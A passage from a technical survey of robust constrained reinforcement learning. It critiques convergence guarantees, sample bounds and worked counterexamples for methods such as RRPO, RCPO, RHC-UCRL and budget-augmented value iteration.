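- If everything passes, it stores the policy and sets $d_0$ to its reward.

The steps multiply action probabilities by an exponential of $Q$, as in RNPG. The two methods are closely related, since Ganguly and colleagues note that their rule approaches CRPO's as $\lambda$ grows.

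Read literally, the printed algorithm stops improving too early. Storing a policy doesn't change it, so if a policy meets the threshold, the algorithm evaluates and stores the same policy again in every later round. In the two-state example, an initial policy with even probabilities has a utility of 0.118, above the threshold of 1/9. The algorithm would never change this policy, and would earn a reward of 1.684 instead of 1.7. At a threshold of 0.01 it would still earn 1.684, although 1.970 is possible. An implementation needs to take a reward step when the policy meets the threshold, as CRPO does.

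The convergence theorem assumes that the errors in the robust $Q$ values are of order $1/\sqrt T$ and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability in its worst model. Starting episodes in random states ensures the latter. The theorem also involves the diameter $c$ of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between two of its models for the same state and action. After $T$ rounds, the loss of reward and the constraint violation are both of order

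$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+c.$$

The first term corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds, and the second doesn't shrink with more computation. Ma and colleagues left the second term out of their first submission and added it after a discussion on the public review site OpenReview exposed an error in the proof.

The term in $c$ makes the theorem much weaker. In the detailed bound, the tolerance has to exceed $2\ell c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\ell$ measures how strongly the frequency of visits to each state depends on the model. With $\gamma=0.9$, $c=0.05$ and $\ell=1$, this threshold is 10, the entire range of possible values. An alternative is to ignore the uncertainty and solve the ordinary constrained problem in the nominal model. Since no model in the set is further than $c$ from the nominal one, the solution's robust reward and utility would fall short by at most $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 4.5.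 The paper acknowledges that a method for a single model should have the same kind of bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer RRPO to a method that isn't robust.

The reason has to come from the experiments, which Ma and colleagues report mainly as plots. In a four-by-six grid world, the agent earns 1 at the target and loses 1 for entering a dangerous cell and 0.1 for any other move. The discounted cost of hitting dangerous cells or the outer boundary must stay below 0.2. Moves always succeed in training but can slip in the test. CRPO learned the short path beside the dangerous cells, while RRPO learned the longer, safer one.

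In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, with a cost of 1 for every step at a speed above 0.06. RRPO and a non-robust method both learned to reach the goal under the training conditions, but RRPO had a much lower cost when gravity was raised from 0.0025 to 0.003. Because these tests compare a robust method with a non-robust one, they support robust evaluation more than the particular switching rule. A separate comparison with a robust version of CRPO, on a simulated running robot, isolates the effect of keeping a record of the best policy. Keeping that record greatly reduced the variance of the reward, partly because CRPO returns a randomly chosen policy from its run.

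### What the guarantees cover

| | Kitamura and colleagues | Ganguly and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy class | All randomised stationary policies | All Markovian policies | All randomised stationary policies |
| Output | One policy, for the final target | The best policy of the run | The last policy stored |
| Oracle | Robust values and gradients, error of order $\varepsilon^2$ | Robust values and $Q$ values, error of order $\varepsilon\xi$, or $\varepsilon^2$ without a margin | Robust $Q$ values, error of order $\varepsilon$ |
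| Main assumptions | Every state has a positive starting probability | Probabilities at most $\beta/\gamma$ times nominal; one policy optimal from every state; known margin for the faster rate | Every policy visits every state; small diameter $c$ |
| Stated rate | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with the margin, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ without | $\varepsilon^{-2}$, plus an error of order $c$ |
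| Main problem | Inferior local minima | Restrictive assumptions and a gap in the proof | Error no better than ignoring the uncertainty |

For the infinite class of randomised stationary policies, these papers provide useful search methods but no general guarantee of near-optimality. A team can run a search from many starting policies, compute the robust values of the results, and keep the best feasible one. It can be as confident that this policy satisfies the constraint as it is in the evaluation and the uncertainty set. But it won't know how far the policy's reward falls short of the optimum unless it also has an upper bound, such as the dual value, which requires exact best responses.

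The rates also leave out the number of samples each evaluation needs. An evaluation with error $e$ typically needs on the order of $1/e^2$ samples. If every evaluation uses fresh samples, Ma and colleagues arrive at $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples in total, again with the extra error of order $c$. When no margin is known, the other two methods need errors of order $\varepsilon^2$, which means $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples for each of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations, or $10^8$ samples in total at $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants.

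Estimating the nominal model once and reusing the data for every evaluation needs far less data than collecting new data each time, as the calculation for Ghosh's 2024 result showed. That result assumed an oracle for finding the best policy. EpiRC-PGS would supply this oracle, except that its inner search can get stuck.

The methods also store a table with a probability for every state and action, which is impractical in a large state space. Ganguly and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks in an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, but leave a guarantee for neural networks to future work. All three papers exclude policies with memory.

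## Guarantees for neural-network and other parametric policies

A robot that sees through a camera usually chooses its actions with a neural network rather than a table of action probabilities. The same adjustable numbers, or parameters, determine the network's behaviour in every situation, which creates difficulties even when the model of the environment is known.

### What shared parameters change

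Suppose a robot arm has brought a rod to the rim of a hole and can either push or ease off. Pushing ends the episode with reward 1 and utility 0.9. If the arm eases off, it looks at the rod again and makes a second choice. Easing off again gives reward 0 and utility 1, while pushing gives zero for both. Expected utility must be at least 0.95, and there is only one model, which is known, and no discounting. A policy that can treat the two looks differently pushes with probability 0.5 at the first and never at the second. Its expected reward is 0.5 and its expected utility is 0.95.

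Now suppose the camera image is the same both times, so that the network pushes with the same probability $p$ at both looks. Its values are

$$V_r=p,\qquad V_c=0.9\,p+(1-p)^2.$$

- The best policy lies outside the class. The network can meet the threshold only by pushing with a probability of at most 0.05, which earns 0.05 instead of 0.5.
- Averages leave the class. The average of the occupancy measures of "always push" and "never push" belongs to the unrestricted optimum, which the network cannot represent. The usual proof of strong duality therefore fails with a single model. The dual value is 0.5, at a multiplier of 10, so the duality gap is 0.45.
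- Gradient methods can stop at a bad policy. Above $p=0.55$, reward and utility both rise with $p$. Gradient ascent on the Lagrangian then ends at "always push" for every multiplier, although that policy violates the constraint.

Mixtures close the duality gap here too, because the proof of strong duality for mixtures holds for any policy class. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between "always push" and "never push" gives a reward of 0.5 and a utility of 0.95. But finding the right networks to mix requires computing best responses, which means searching globally over the parameters.

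A larger network reduces the first problem. If some parameter setting gives a policy within distance $r$ of the best policy in every state, the robust values of the two policies differ by at most $r/(1-\gamma)^2$, by the same bound as for grids. Local optima and the duality gap caused by model uncertainty can remain, since both occur even when the policy is a full table of action probabilities.

### From heuristics to stationary points

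Reazul Hasan Russel, Mouhacine Benosman and Jeroen Van Baar proposed one of the two heuristic methods from 2020, and Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues proposed the other, for continuous control. Both methods compute robust values and then improve the policy with a non-robust update. Wang and colleagues object that the worst model changes with the policy, so the update does not follow the gradient of the robust value.

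The worst model can change as the policy changes, but this alone does not make the update incorrect. If the worst model is unique, the gradient of the robust value equals the ordinary policy gradient with that model held fixed. This gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the worst model, so an update that combines robust values with state visits from the nominal simulator is incorrect.

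Wang and colleagues use the true gradient. Their method alternates between a step on the policy's parameters and a step on the multiplier, which has an upper limit. It allows any policy class whose action probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, including suitable neural networks. After on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, at least one pair of policy and multiplier is nearly stationary, meaning the next step would barely change either.

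The theorem requires the gradient of the Lagrangian to change smoothly. For contamination sets it doesn't, because the adversary's choice of the worst next state puts kinks in the robust value. The paper therefore replaces the minimum over next states with

$$\frac1\sigma\ln\sum_{s}e^{\sigma V(s)},\qquad \sigma<0,$$

which differs from the minimum by at most $\ln|S|/|\sigma|$ for $|S|$ states. The result is a stationary point of this smoothed Lagrangian, which may be far from the best policy.

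The returned policy may also be infeasible. The paper proves that the violation is at most $2\epsilon$ if the multiplier's next value is strictly below its upper limit, but then drops this condition and concludes that the algorithm always returns a feasible policy. The condition fails for the network at the rim. "Always push" violates the constraint, so the multiplier rises to its limit. After that, neither the policy nor the multiplier changes, and the utility remains at 0.9.

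The experiments used randomly generated problems, a frozen-lake task and a taxi task, all with finitely many states. Both the new method and a heuristic built on the 2020 idea met the constraint in the worst case, while a non-robust method did not. The new method obtained more reward than the heuristic. The experiments are useful for comparing the updates, but they don't test large networks.

### Bounds on a single update

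Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, ask for less than convergence to the best policy. They bound how much harm any one update can do. Their method, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), keeps the worst models for reward and utility separate:

1. Estimate the current policy's worst model for the reward and its worst model for the utility, by gradient descent on the transition probabilities.
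2. In the first model, look for a policy with a higher reward among those close to the current one. The average KL divergence between the two may be at most $\delta$.
3. In the second model, approximate the constraint by a linear function and move to the nearest policy that satisfies it.

The justification starts from a short inequality. Let $P'$ be the worst model for the new policy $\pi'$. The old policy's robust value cannot exceed its value in $P'$, so

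$$V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\ \ge\ V_r^{\pi',P'}-V_r^{\pi,P'}.$$

The right-hand side compares two policies in the same model, a case that standard theory covers. However, $P'$ is unknown until the new policy is chosen. RCPO uses the old policy's worst-case model in its place, and the paper shows that this approximation is correct to first order for small updates.

For a feasible starting policy, the main theorem bounds the loss of robust reward and the constraint violation after one update. Both bounds shrink as $\delta$ decreases. For an infeasible starting policy, a second theorem adds terms that grow with the existing violation. The paper calls the first bound a guarantee of "worst-case reward improvement", but it can only bound the loss, since no update can improve an optimal policy. Small losses could add up over many updates, and no theorem bounds the distance from the optimum.

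The limits are also loose. They contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 8 million at the discount factor of 0.995 that the team used for its neural-network experiment. Values are at most 200 at that discount factor, so the theorem is informative only for very small updates. Another factor is the number of actions, so the theorem covers continuous states but not continuous actions. A third factor compares how often a policy visits each state in different models. The paper says this factor is finite if episodes can start in any state, but that claim holds only for finitely many states and not in general for continuous ones.

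Finally, the theorem assumes that the value under each estimated worst model is within $\epsilon$ of the value under the true one. Sun and colleagues argue that a large enough network can satisfy this when states are continuous. Such a network can represent the worst model, but gradient descent may converge to a less harmful one, which would make the policy appear safer than it is.

In the experiments on small problems, the uncertainty set was a KL ball. RCPO met the constraint throughout training in a gambling problem, where all four other methods violated it, including the one by Mankowitz and colleagues. On a frozen lake, only RCPO met the constraint. Every method met it in a third problem, which was too easy to distinguish them. The neural-network experiment used Point Gather, a simulated task with a safety constraint. With Gaussian noise added to the simulator, RCPO got much more reward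 than three non-robust methods, and its trained policy met the constraint. This shows robustness to that noise, but random noise is a milder test than the worst model in an uncertainty set.

### Mirror descent against a shared worst model

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) trains an adversary alongside the policy. In each round, the algorithm takes several policy steps to improve the Lagrangian, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. It then takes steps on the transition model to worsen the same Lagrangian, so reward and constraint share one adversary, and updates the multipliers.

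Sharing is harmless in the problem as the paper first states it, where the multipliers are chosen last. If any model violates the constraint, the multipliers can make the objective arbitrarily bad. If none does, the best multipliers are zero and only the worst reward counts. The stated problem is therefore equivalent to the robust constrained problem. The algorithm, however, addresses a different problem, because it chooses the model against the current, finite multipliers.

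The invented friction example from the start shows the effect. One policy has reward 5 and utility 9 with slippery pads, and reward 8 and utility 4 with sticky ones. For multipliers below 0.6, the shared adversary chooses slippery pads because they make the weighted sum smaller. The policy then appears to exceed the utility threshold of 6 by 3. If no policy has a higher reward with slippery pads, the multiplier stays at zero and the algorithm has no reason to change the policy, even though it violates the constraint by 2 with sticky pads.

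The paper's main sampling theorem is compatible with this outcome. It states that about $\epsilon^{-3}$ simulated transitions suffice for an error of order $\epsilon$, so the error bound after $T$ transitions shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. But the reward loss and constraint violation are averages over all rounds, and each round's values are measured in the model that the shared adversary chose in that round. Neither average bounds the violation in the constraint's own worst model, and surpluses in some rounds can offset shortfalls in others. The theorem also bounds the loss in the Lagrangian, again with the shared adversary.

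The theorem also needs a small uncertainty set. With one constraint, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the stated condition gives a radius of about 0.00004 in the L1 distance, up to an unstated constant. A policy trained without robustness would lose less than 0.01 over such a set, on a scale where values reach 10. The proof seems to underestimate the effect of a changing model, because it lets the changes between rounds cancel and counts only the distance between the first and last models. If the adversary keeps switching between two models, the changes can add up, and the error may not shrink with more rounds.

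When exact values and gradients are available, the paper states a much faster rate, $1/T$, for the robust Lagrangian. This proof has a more basic problem. It replaces the real training run with an imagined run of ordinary gradient descent in the latest worst-case model, ending at the same policy. Such a run exists for any policy, so the argument would show that every policy is nearly optimal if the bound did not include a constant that depends on where the imagined run starts. That constant can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the bound useless. The paper's exponential rate for a version with an entropy bonus relies on the same substitution.

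The $T^{-1/3}$ rate holds for finite states and actions, with a separate softmax score for each state-action pair. For continuous spaces, Bossens and Nitanda extend the definition of their distance between policies and replace the tables with fitted functions. The rate doesn't cover their neural-network version, but in tests with altered dynamics, that version scored higher than robust variants of existing methods on reward minus a penalty for constraint violations.

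### Learning against an adversarial policy

When a car merges into a busy lane, the other drivers react to it. An aggressive merge may provoke one of them to block the way. In their 2026 work on adversarial policies, Ganguly and colleagues argue that a ball around a nominal model describes such reactions poorly. They give the adversary actions of its own:

$$s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)+\omega_h,$$

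where $a_h$ is the agent's action, $\bar a_h$ the adversary's, and $\omega_h$ random noise. The function $f$ is unknown. Both sides follow deterministic policies, $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$, over episodes of $H$ steps. The agent maximises its worst-case reward and must keep its worst-case utility above $b$.

Here too, reward and utility can have different worst adversaries. The paper replaces the Lagrangian with a rectified penalty, which ignores surplus utility, as the extraction rule of Sengupta and colleagues does:

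$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\,\big(b-J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\big)_+\Big].$$

$J_r$ and $J_u$ are the expected totals of reward and utility, and $\lambda$ is a large fixed number. A shared adversary does little harm in this formula. If a policy meets the constraint against every adversary, the penalty is always zero and the policy's score, which is the minimum over adversaries, equals its worst-case reward. If a policy's worst shortfall is $s$, its score is at most $R-\lambda s$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. The best feasible policy scores its worst-case reward $v$, so the solution has a shortfall of at most $(R-v)/\lambda$ and earns at least $v$. The argument does not use strong duality and works for any class of policies.

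The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns $f$ from data and estimates the uncertainty of what it has learned. In each episode, the agent's policy solves the penalised problem under the most favourable dynamics that the data allow, which encourages exploration. The adversary's policy then minimises the same objective under the least favourable dynamics. Playing the two policies against each other produces data that improve the model. Training therefore requires controlling the adversary, which is possible in a simulator but not with real drivers.

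The theory assumes that $f$, both policies, the reward, the utility and the uncertainty measure are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change of input causes at most a proportionally small change of output. It also assumes that the true dynamics stay within the model's stated uncertainty. Over $T$ episodes, the total loss of worst-case reward (the regret) is then of order

$$(L_r+\lambda L_u)\,\beta_T^{H}\,C^{H}H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T},\qquad C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2}.$$

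The $L$'s are Lipschitz constants, $\beta_T$ scales the uncertainty, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. The total violation, which counts only shortfalls, has a bound of the same form, with $L_u(1+\alpha)$ in place of the first factor.

Both bounds grow faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ in their formulas. The theorem sets $\lambda=T^\kappa$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2, which multiplies the regret by $T^\kappa$. The violation contains a term of order $T/\lambda=T^{1-\kappa}$, which the paper includes in $\alpha$. If the other factors grow slowly, the best balance is $\kappa=1/4$. Both totals then grow like $T^{3/4}$, and the averages per episode still go to zero, like $T^{-1/4}$.

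The factor $C^H$ is far more serious. It arises because an error in the predicted state can grow by a factor of $C$ at every step. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, $L_f$ is at least 1, since a cart that starts further along the track also ends up further along. So $C$ is at least 2, and for 500 steps $C^H$ is at least $3\times10^{150}$. The theorem shows that learning eventually succeeds under its assumptions, but the number of episodes it gives is too large to be useful for a task this long.

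The paper measures violation against the adversary that was played, which may not be the worst one for the utility. The played adversary minimises the penalised objective, so the shortfall it causes under the pessimistic dynamics is within $R/\lambda$ of the largest possible. Adding $R/\lambda$ and the model error to the bound extends it to the worst adversary without changing its order.

There is a larger gap between the algorithm in the theorem and the one in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves the max-min problem exactly in every episode, which Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do. In the experiments, they train neural networks for both policies by actor-critic learning, in which one network estimates values and another is updated using the gradient of those estimates. The agent's updates aim to raise the estimated value, while the adversary's aim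 to lower it. This procedure can stop at a local solution or fail to converge. They also chose fixed penalties by hand.

| Task | Penalty | RHC-UCRL | Version without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, cost limit 30 | 30 | Reward near 500 after about 4,000 episodes; cost below the limit | Slightly lower reward; over the limit from about episode 1,000 |
| Pendulum | 50 | Stable after about 1,000 episodes; cost within the limit | Higher reward; over the limit throughout |

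In CartPole the adversary disturbs the velocities of the cart and pole, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. In Pendulum it disturbs the angle and angular velocity, and the cost is 1 whenever the pendulum's height is below 0.7. The penalty kept the cost down against a trained adversary, but the only baseline ignores the constraint, so the results don't show an advantage over other robust constrained methods.

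Both tasks also break the Lipschitz assumptions. CartPole has two separate actions, and a deterministic policy that varies continuously with the state cannot switch between them. Pendulum's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a height of 0.7.

### What is known when the model is certain

For ordinary constrained MDPs, theory comes much closer to what a user of neural networks needs. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, bound the reward loss and constraint violation of the final policy, rather than an average over the training run. Both are of order

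$$\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{bias}}^{1/6}.$$

The first term shrinks with more data. The second comes from the limits of the policy class. It depends on how closely a change in the network's parameters can reproduce the desired changes in action probabilities, in the states visited by the optimal policy of a slightly modified problem. If the class can represent every policy, $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ can be zero. For the network at the rim it is positive, because the network cannot push more at the first look without also pushing more at the second.

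Because of the sixth root, an $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ of one in a million still contributes 0.1, before constants. The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples for a policy class without this error, but if the class has a fixed error, $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples are enough to reach the level at which that error dominates.

The theorem also assumes that every direction in parameter space changes the policy by at least a minimum amount. A table of softmax scores, the paper's example of a class without approximation error, violates this assumption because adding the same number to all scores in a state does not change the policy. The theorem is therefore less general than its title suggests, but it does bound the distance to the best of all policies, including those the network cannot represent. None of the robust methods above has a sound bound of this kind for neural networks.

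### Where the proof breaks under model uncertainty

The proof compares the network with a saddle point, which is a policy and a set of multipliers where neither can improve the Lagrangian by changing alone. The proof makes this saddle point unique by adding a small entropy bonus and a small quadratic term for the multipliers.

| Step in the proof | What it relies on | With an uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|
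| Choose the saddle point as the target | Strong duality over all randomised policies | Fails in general, as the two-state example shows |
| Fit the update to the advantages of each action | One value function for $r+\lambda c$ | Reward and utility need separate value functions |
| Show that the update brings the network closer to the target | One set of weights on states, from one model | The weights differ between reward and utility, and change with the worst models |
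| Show that the errors of policy and multiplier shrink together | The inequalities that define a saddle point | Fails without a saddle point |
| Turn closeness to the target into a bound on values | Similar policies have similar values | Carries over if the weights cover the relevant states in every model |
| Remove the entropy bonus and quadratic term | Strong duality again | Fails in general |

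The proof uses strong duality only for the class of all randomised policies, not for the networks themselves, which can have a duality gap. A larger network would therefore not make the proof work for the robust problem.

Mixtures would restore strong duality, but the third step would still fail. In a single model, that step uses the identity

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a),$$

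where the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once before continuing with $\pi$. For a robust reward without constraints, the left-hand side is still at most the right-hand side if the latter uses the worst model of $\pi$. That inequality is enough for many convergence proofs. With a constraint, there are two such inequalities, and each weights the states by a different model.

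The crooked rod from the discussion of best responses shows the problem. Once the rod is crooked, the advantages of forcing it in and putting it down cancel in the weighted sum, so an update based on that sum leaves that choice unchanged, even though forcing it in is worth 0.45 more at the start. A true robust gradient finds this improvement because it weights reward and utility by how often crooked rods occur in their separate worst models. There is no proof that following such gradients leads to the best policy, and the local optima found earlier show that it sometimes doesn't.

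### Checking a finished network

A team can still train a network by any of these methods and then compute its robust reward and utility. This avoids the duality problem, because each evaluation concerns one fixed policy and one signal. With continuous states, however, even evaluation is difficult. Li and colleagues explain why the two usual approaches can fail:

- Regression adjusts a fitted value function until it satisfies the robust recursion as nearly as possible. The worst-case minimum makes this a non-convex problem, so the fit can get stuck.
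- Repeated sweeps shrink the error when the program stores every value exactly. If it has to replace the result of each sweep with the nearest function it can represent, the combined step may enlarge the error, and the values can diverge even for linear functions.

An earlier remedy needs essentially the same severe limit on the transition probabilities as the convergence proof for RNPG.

Li and colleagues' own method, which handles blends of finitely many simulators, avoids that restriction. Its evaluation step works for any fixed policy, up to the error from approximating the true values with linear functions. The paper considers only a reward, but a team can repeat the evaluation with the utility in place of the reward. If the approximation error is small and known, subtracting it from the result gives a guarantee for the constraint, however the network was trained.

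The guarantee covers only blends of the chosen simulators. If the team uses friction values of 0.5 and 1, a blend produces the outcome of one or the other at random. With a friction of 0.75, the rod may slip to a position that neither simulator produces, which the guarantee does not cover.

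## Policies that remember how much of the constraint has been met

A policy that looks only at the current state treats two visits to that state alike, whatever happened before. With a constraint, the past can matter, because a policy that has already collected enough utility can pursue reward. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, by Ganguly and Ghosh, builds an algorithm on this idea for finitely many states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps. They have revised the paper heavily. In the first version, posted in November 2025, they claimed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible policy. In the latest, they claim only to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in a smaller class, and they call the original aim an open question.

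### The best last action depends on the past

Their example has three steps and a utility threshold of 1. The environment first moves the agent at random to one of two intermediate states. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a utility of 1. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. In the simulator, the agent reaches each intermediate state with probability 1/2, and we let this probability vary between 0.25 and 0.75.

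A policy with memory takes at the end whatever it has not yet received, so every path has a reward of 1 and a utility of 1 in every model. A memoryless policy has to choose utility with the same probability $q$ on both paths, and its robust values are

$$V_r=1.25-q,\qquad V_c=0.25+q.$$

The memoryless policy needs $q=0.75$ to meet the threshold, which leaves a reward of 0.5. If the model were known, $q=0.5$ would give an expected reward and utility of 1 each. Under uncertainty, the policy has to allow for a shortage of utility stops and a shortage of reward stops, although both cannot happen in the same model. For a ball of radius $\rho$ in KL divergence, the loss is about $\sqrt{2\rho}$.

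Drawing a memoryless policy at random at the start of each episode doesn't help here. Both values are linear in $q$, so every mixture has the same values as some single memoryless policy, and there is no duality gap. Strong duality can hold for a class of policies even when the best policy in it earns only half the reward that a policy with memory could.

The loss comes from the trade-off between reward and utility. Without a constraint, as Grand-Clément shows, some stationary policy is optimal for a rectangular uncertainty set, even among policies with memory. This also means that memory is never needed just to satisfy a single constraint. Maximising the worst-case utility alone is a robust problem without constraints, so if any policy meets the threshold, a memoryless one does too. (In episodes of fixed length, it may have to take the step number into account.)

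### Fixed and changing worst cases

A policy with memory can meet its constraint against a static adversary, which fixes one model for the whole episode, and still violate it against a dynamic one. The example that Ganguly and Ghosh give has four steps and a utility threshold of 1/2:

1. The agent goes left or right with equal probability. Going right pays a utility of 1/2, and going left pays nothing.
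2. Both routes lead to the same middle state.
3. From there, chance leads to X with an uncertain probability $p$, and otherwise to Y.
4. At X and Y, the agent can take either a reward of 1 or a utility of 1/2. If it went left, it takes the utility at X and the reward at Y. If it went right, it does the opposite.

The expected utility is $p/2$ after going left and $1/2+(1-p)/2$ after going right. For any fixed $p$, the average of the two is 1/2, so the policy is feasible against a static adversary. If $p$ can vary between 0.25 and 0.75, a dynamic adversary sets it to 0.25 after a left turn and 0.75 after a right turn. The average then falls to 0.375, so the policy violates the constraint.

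A dynamic adversary can always repeat the same choice, so a constraint that holds against it also holds against a static one. But planning against a dynamic adversary can be too cautious when an unknown quantity, such as the friction of a gripper's pads, stays fixed. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states and no choice of action, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. The process moves to the first state with an unknown probability $\lambda$, whatever the current state, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. At $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case value is about 5 if $\lambda$ is fixed. An adversary that can change $\lambda$ at each step can make the states alternate, which reduces the value to 0.

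When the model changes and the uncertainty set is rectangular, an agent also gains nothing by learning about the model during an episode. A record of collected utility tracks how much of the constraint has been met, unlike the memory that would let the arm learn its friction from the first grasp.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Ganguly and Ghosh call their method Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI). It keeps a remaining budget $z$, the utility that the policy still has to collect. The budget starts at the threshold $b$ and changes by

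$$z_{h+1}=z_h-c(s_h,a_h).$$

At the end of the episode, $-z_{H+1}$ is the collected utility minus the threshold, so a negative budget means that the policy collected more utility than the threshold. A policy is feasible if the worst-case expectation of $-z_{H+1}$ is at least 0.

The policy may now depend on the pair $(s,z)$. RCVI works backwards from the last step, where the final values are $V_c=-z$ and $V_r=0$. For each state, budget and action it computes

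$$Q_c(s,z,a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_c\big(s',z-c(s,a)\big),$$

$$Q_r(s,z,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_r\big(s',z-c(s,a)\big).$$

It then chooses the action probabilities with a linear program:

$$\max_\pi\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q_r(s,z,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q_c(s,z,a)\ge-\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a small allowance for estimation errors. With only one constraint, the solution mixes at most two actions.

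In the three-step example with $\kappa=0$, the agent reaches the final state with a budget of either 1 or 0. At a budget of 1, taking the reward would give $Q_c=-1$, so the program takes the utility. At a budget of 0, both actions satisfy the constraint, and the program takes the reward. These choices give the policy with memory that earns 1.

The uncertainty set must be redefined on the enlarged states. The budget update is exact, so only the next physical state is uncertain. Each physical state-action pair now appears once for every budget level, and the adversary may choose a different model for each copy. This makes the enlarged set rectangular, so the recursion works, but it also makes the adversary dynamic. In the left-right example, the middle state appears with two budgets. A static adversary would have to use the same $p$ for both, so the set would not be rectangular.

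Budget tracking is older than its robust version. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state to handle constraints that must hold with probability one. Training with random starting budgets can then produce one policy for a range of limits. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that the extra state variable is often crucial for constraints on averages too.

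The first version of the paper by Ganguly and Ghosh included a theorem that a policy needs to depend only on the state and the remaining budget. This is false in general when the constraint is on expected utility, as a new example shows. The agent moves to state A with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise to state B. State A gives a reward of 1 and leads to a final state. State B leads to the same final state half the time, and otherwise the episode ends with a utility of 1. In the final state, the agent chooses either a reward of 1 or a utility of 1/2. The threshold for expected utility is 1/2.

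The budget in the final state is 1/2 on both routes. A policy that remembers the route can take the utility after A and the reward after B, which meets the threshold exactly and earns 0.625 in the worst case. A policy that depends only on the budget must take the utility with probability 6/7 on both routes, and earns 0.34.

### How many samples and budget levels

For total variation balls, with rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, the latest proof needs about

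$$\frac{15\,|S||A|H^5}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{768\,H^3|S||A||Z|}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

simulated transitions, where $|Z|$ is the number of budget levels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy then violates the constraint by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least the comparison reward minus $\epsilon$. The rate in $\epsilon$ is the same as in Ghosh's 2024 result, but without the policy-optimisation oracle.

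The fifth power of $H$ arises because each of the $H$ steps needs its own samples, and the number needed per step grows as $H^4$. With $N$ samples per state, action and step, each worst-case average has an error of order $H/\sqrt N$, because values can be as large as $H$. These errors add up to $H^2/\sqrt N$ over the episode, so $N$ has to be of order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ to keep the total error near $\epsilon$.

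The bound depends on the number of budget levels only through the logarithm, just as it depends on the number of policies when a list of policies is evaluated on shared data. The next physical state does not depend on the budget, so the same $N$ transitions can be used for every level. RCVI draws fresh samples at each step, so the values it averages depend only on data from later steps, and Hoeffding's inequality applies.

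If utilities can take any value, RCVI rounds the budget down to a grid. Each rounding credits the policy with at most one grid spacing of utility that it has not collected. There are $H+1$ roundings, including the one at the start, so a spacing of $\epsilon/(3(H+1))$ keeps the total error within $\epsilon/3$.

For $H=10$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the spacing is about 0.015. The budget can range from $-10$ to 10, which gives some 1,320 levels. A problem with 20 states then needs about 26,400 linear programs per step, or 264,000 in all. Each is tiny, so this is an easy computation. (The first version put the number of levels at $2H/\epsilon$, or 40 here. The spacing it proposed would actually require 400.)

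The number of samples is a bigger problem. With four actions and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 28.8, of which the grid contributes only 7.2. But the bound still comes to about 17 million transitions for every state, action and step, or 14 billion in total. Reserving part of the allowed error for rounding makes the total two to three times larger.

For KL balls, one condition on the estimated probabilities covers every possible value function, so the bound does not involve the grid. But it contains the factor $1/(\rho\zeta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. For $\rho=0.05$ and $\zeta=0.01$, this factor is 4 million. For chi-squared balls, which measure distance by squared relative differences in probability, the bound grows like $4/\rho^2$ for small $\rho$. Both bounds get worse as the ball shrinks, even though the problem approaches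 an ordinary constrained one. This growth is therefore probably due to the proofs rather than the problem.

Several constraints would require several budgets. Two constraints at this accuracy give about 1.7 million budget combinations and 35 million linear programs per step.

### A comparison with unusually strict policies

The reward guarantee compares RCVI with policies that reach the utility threshold on every possible path. The original problem requires only that average utility reach the threshold in the worst model, and RCVI's own policy has to meet only this weaker requirement, again within $\epsilon$.

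For the stricter requirement, a policy only needs to remember the remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a single model and a cost that must stay within its budget at every moment. They show that some deterministic policy that tracks the state and the cost so far is optimal, while memoryless policies can be arbitrarily bad even with one state, two actions and two steps. Finding the optimum is NP-hard because the knapsack problem is a special case, in which each step offers an item with a value and a weight. When tracking exact costs would create too many states, McMahan and Zhu round the costs down, as Ganguly and Ghosh do with the budget.

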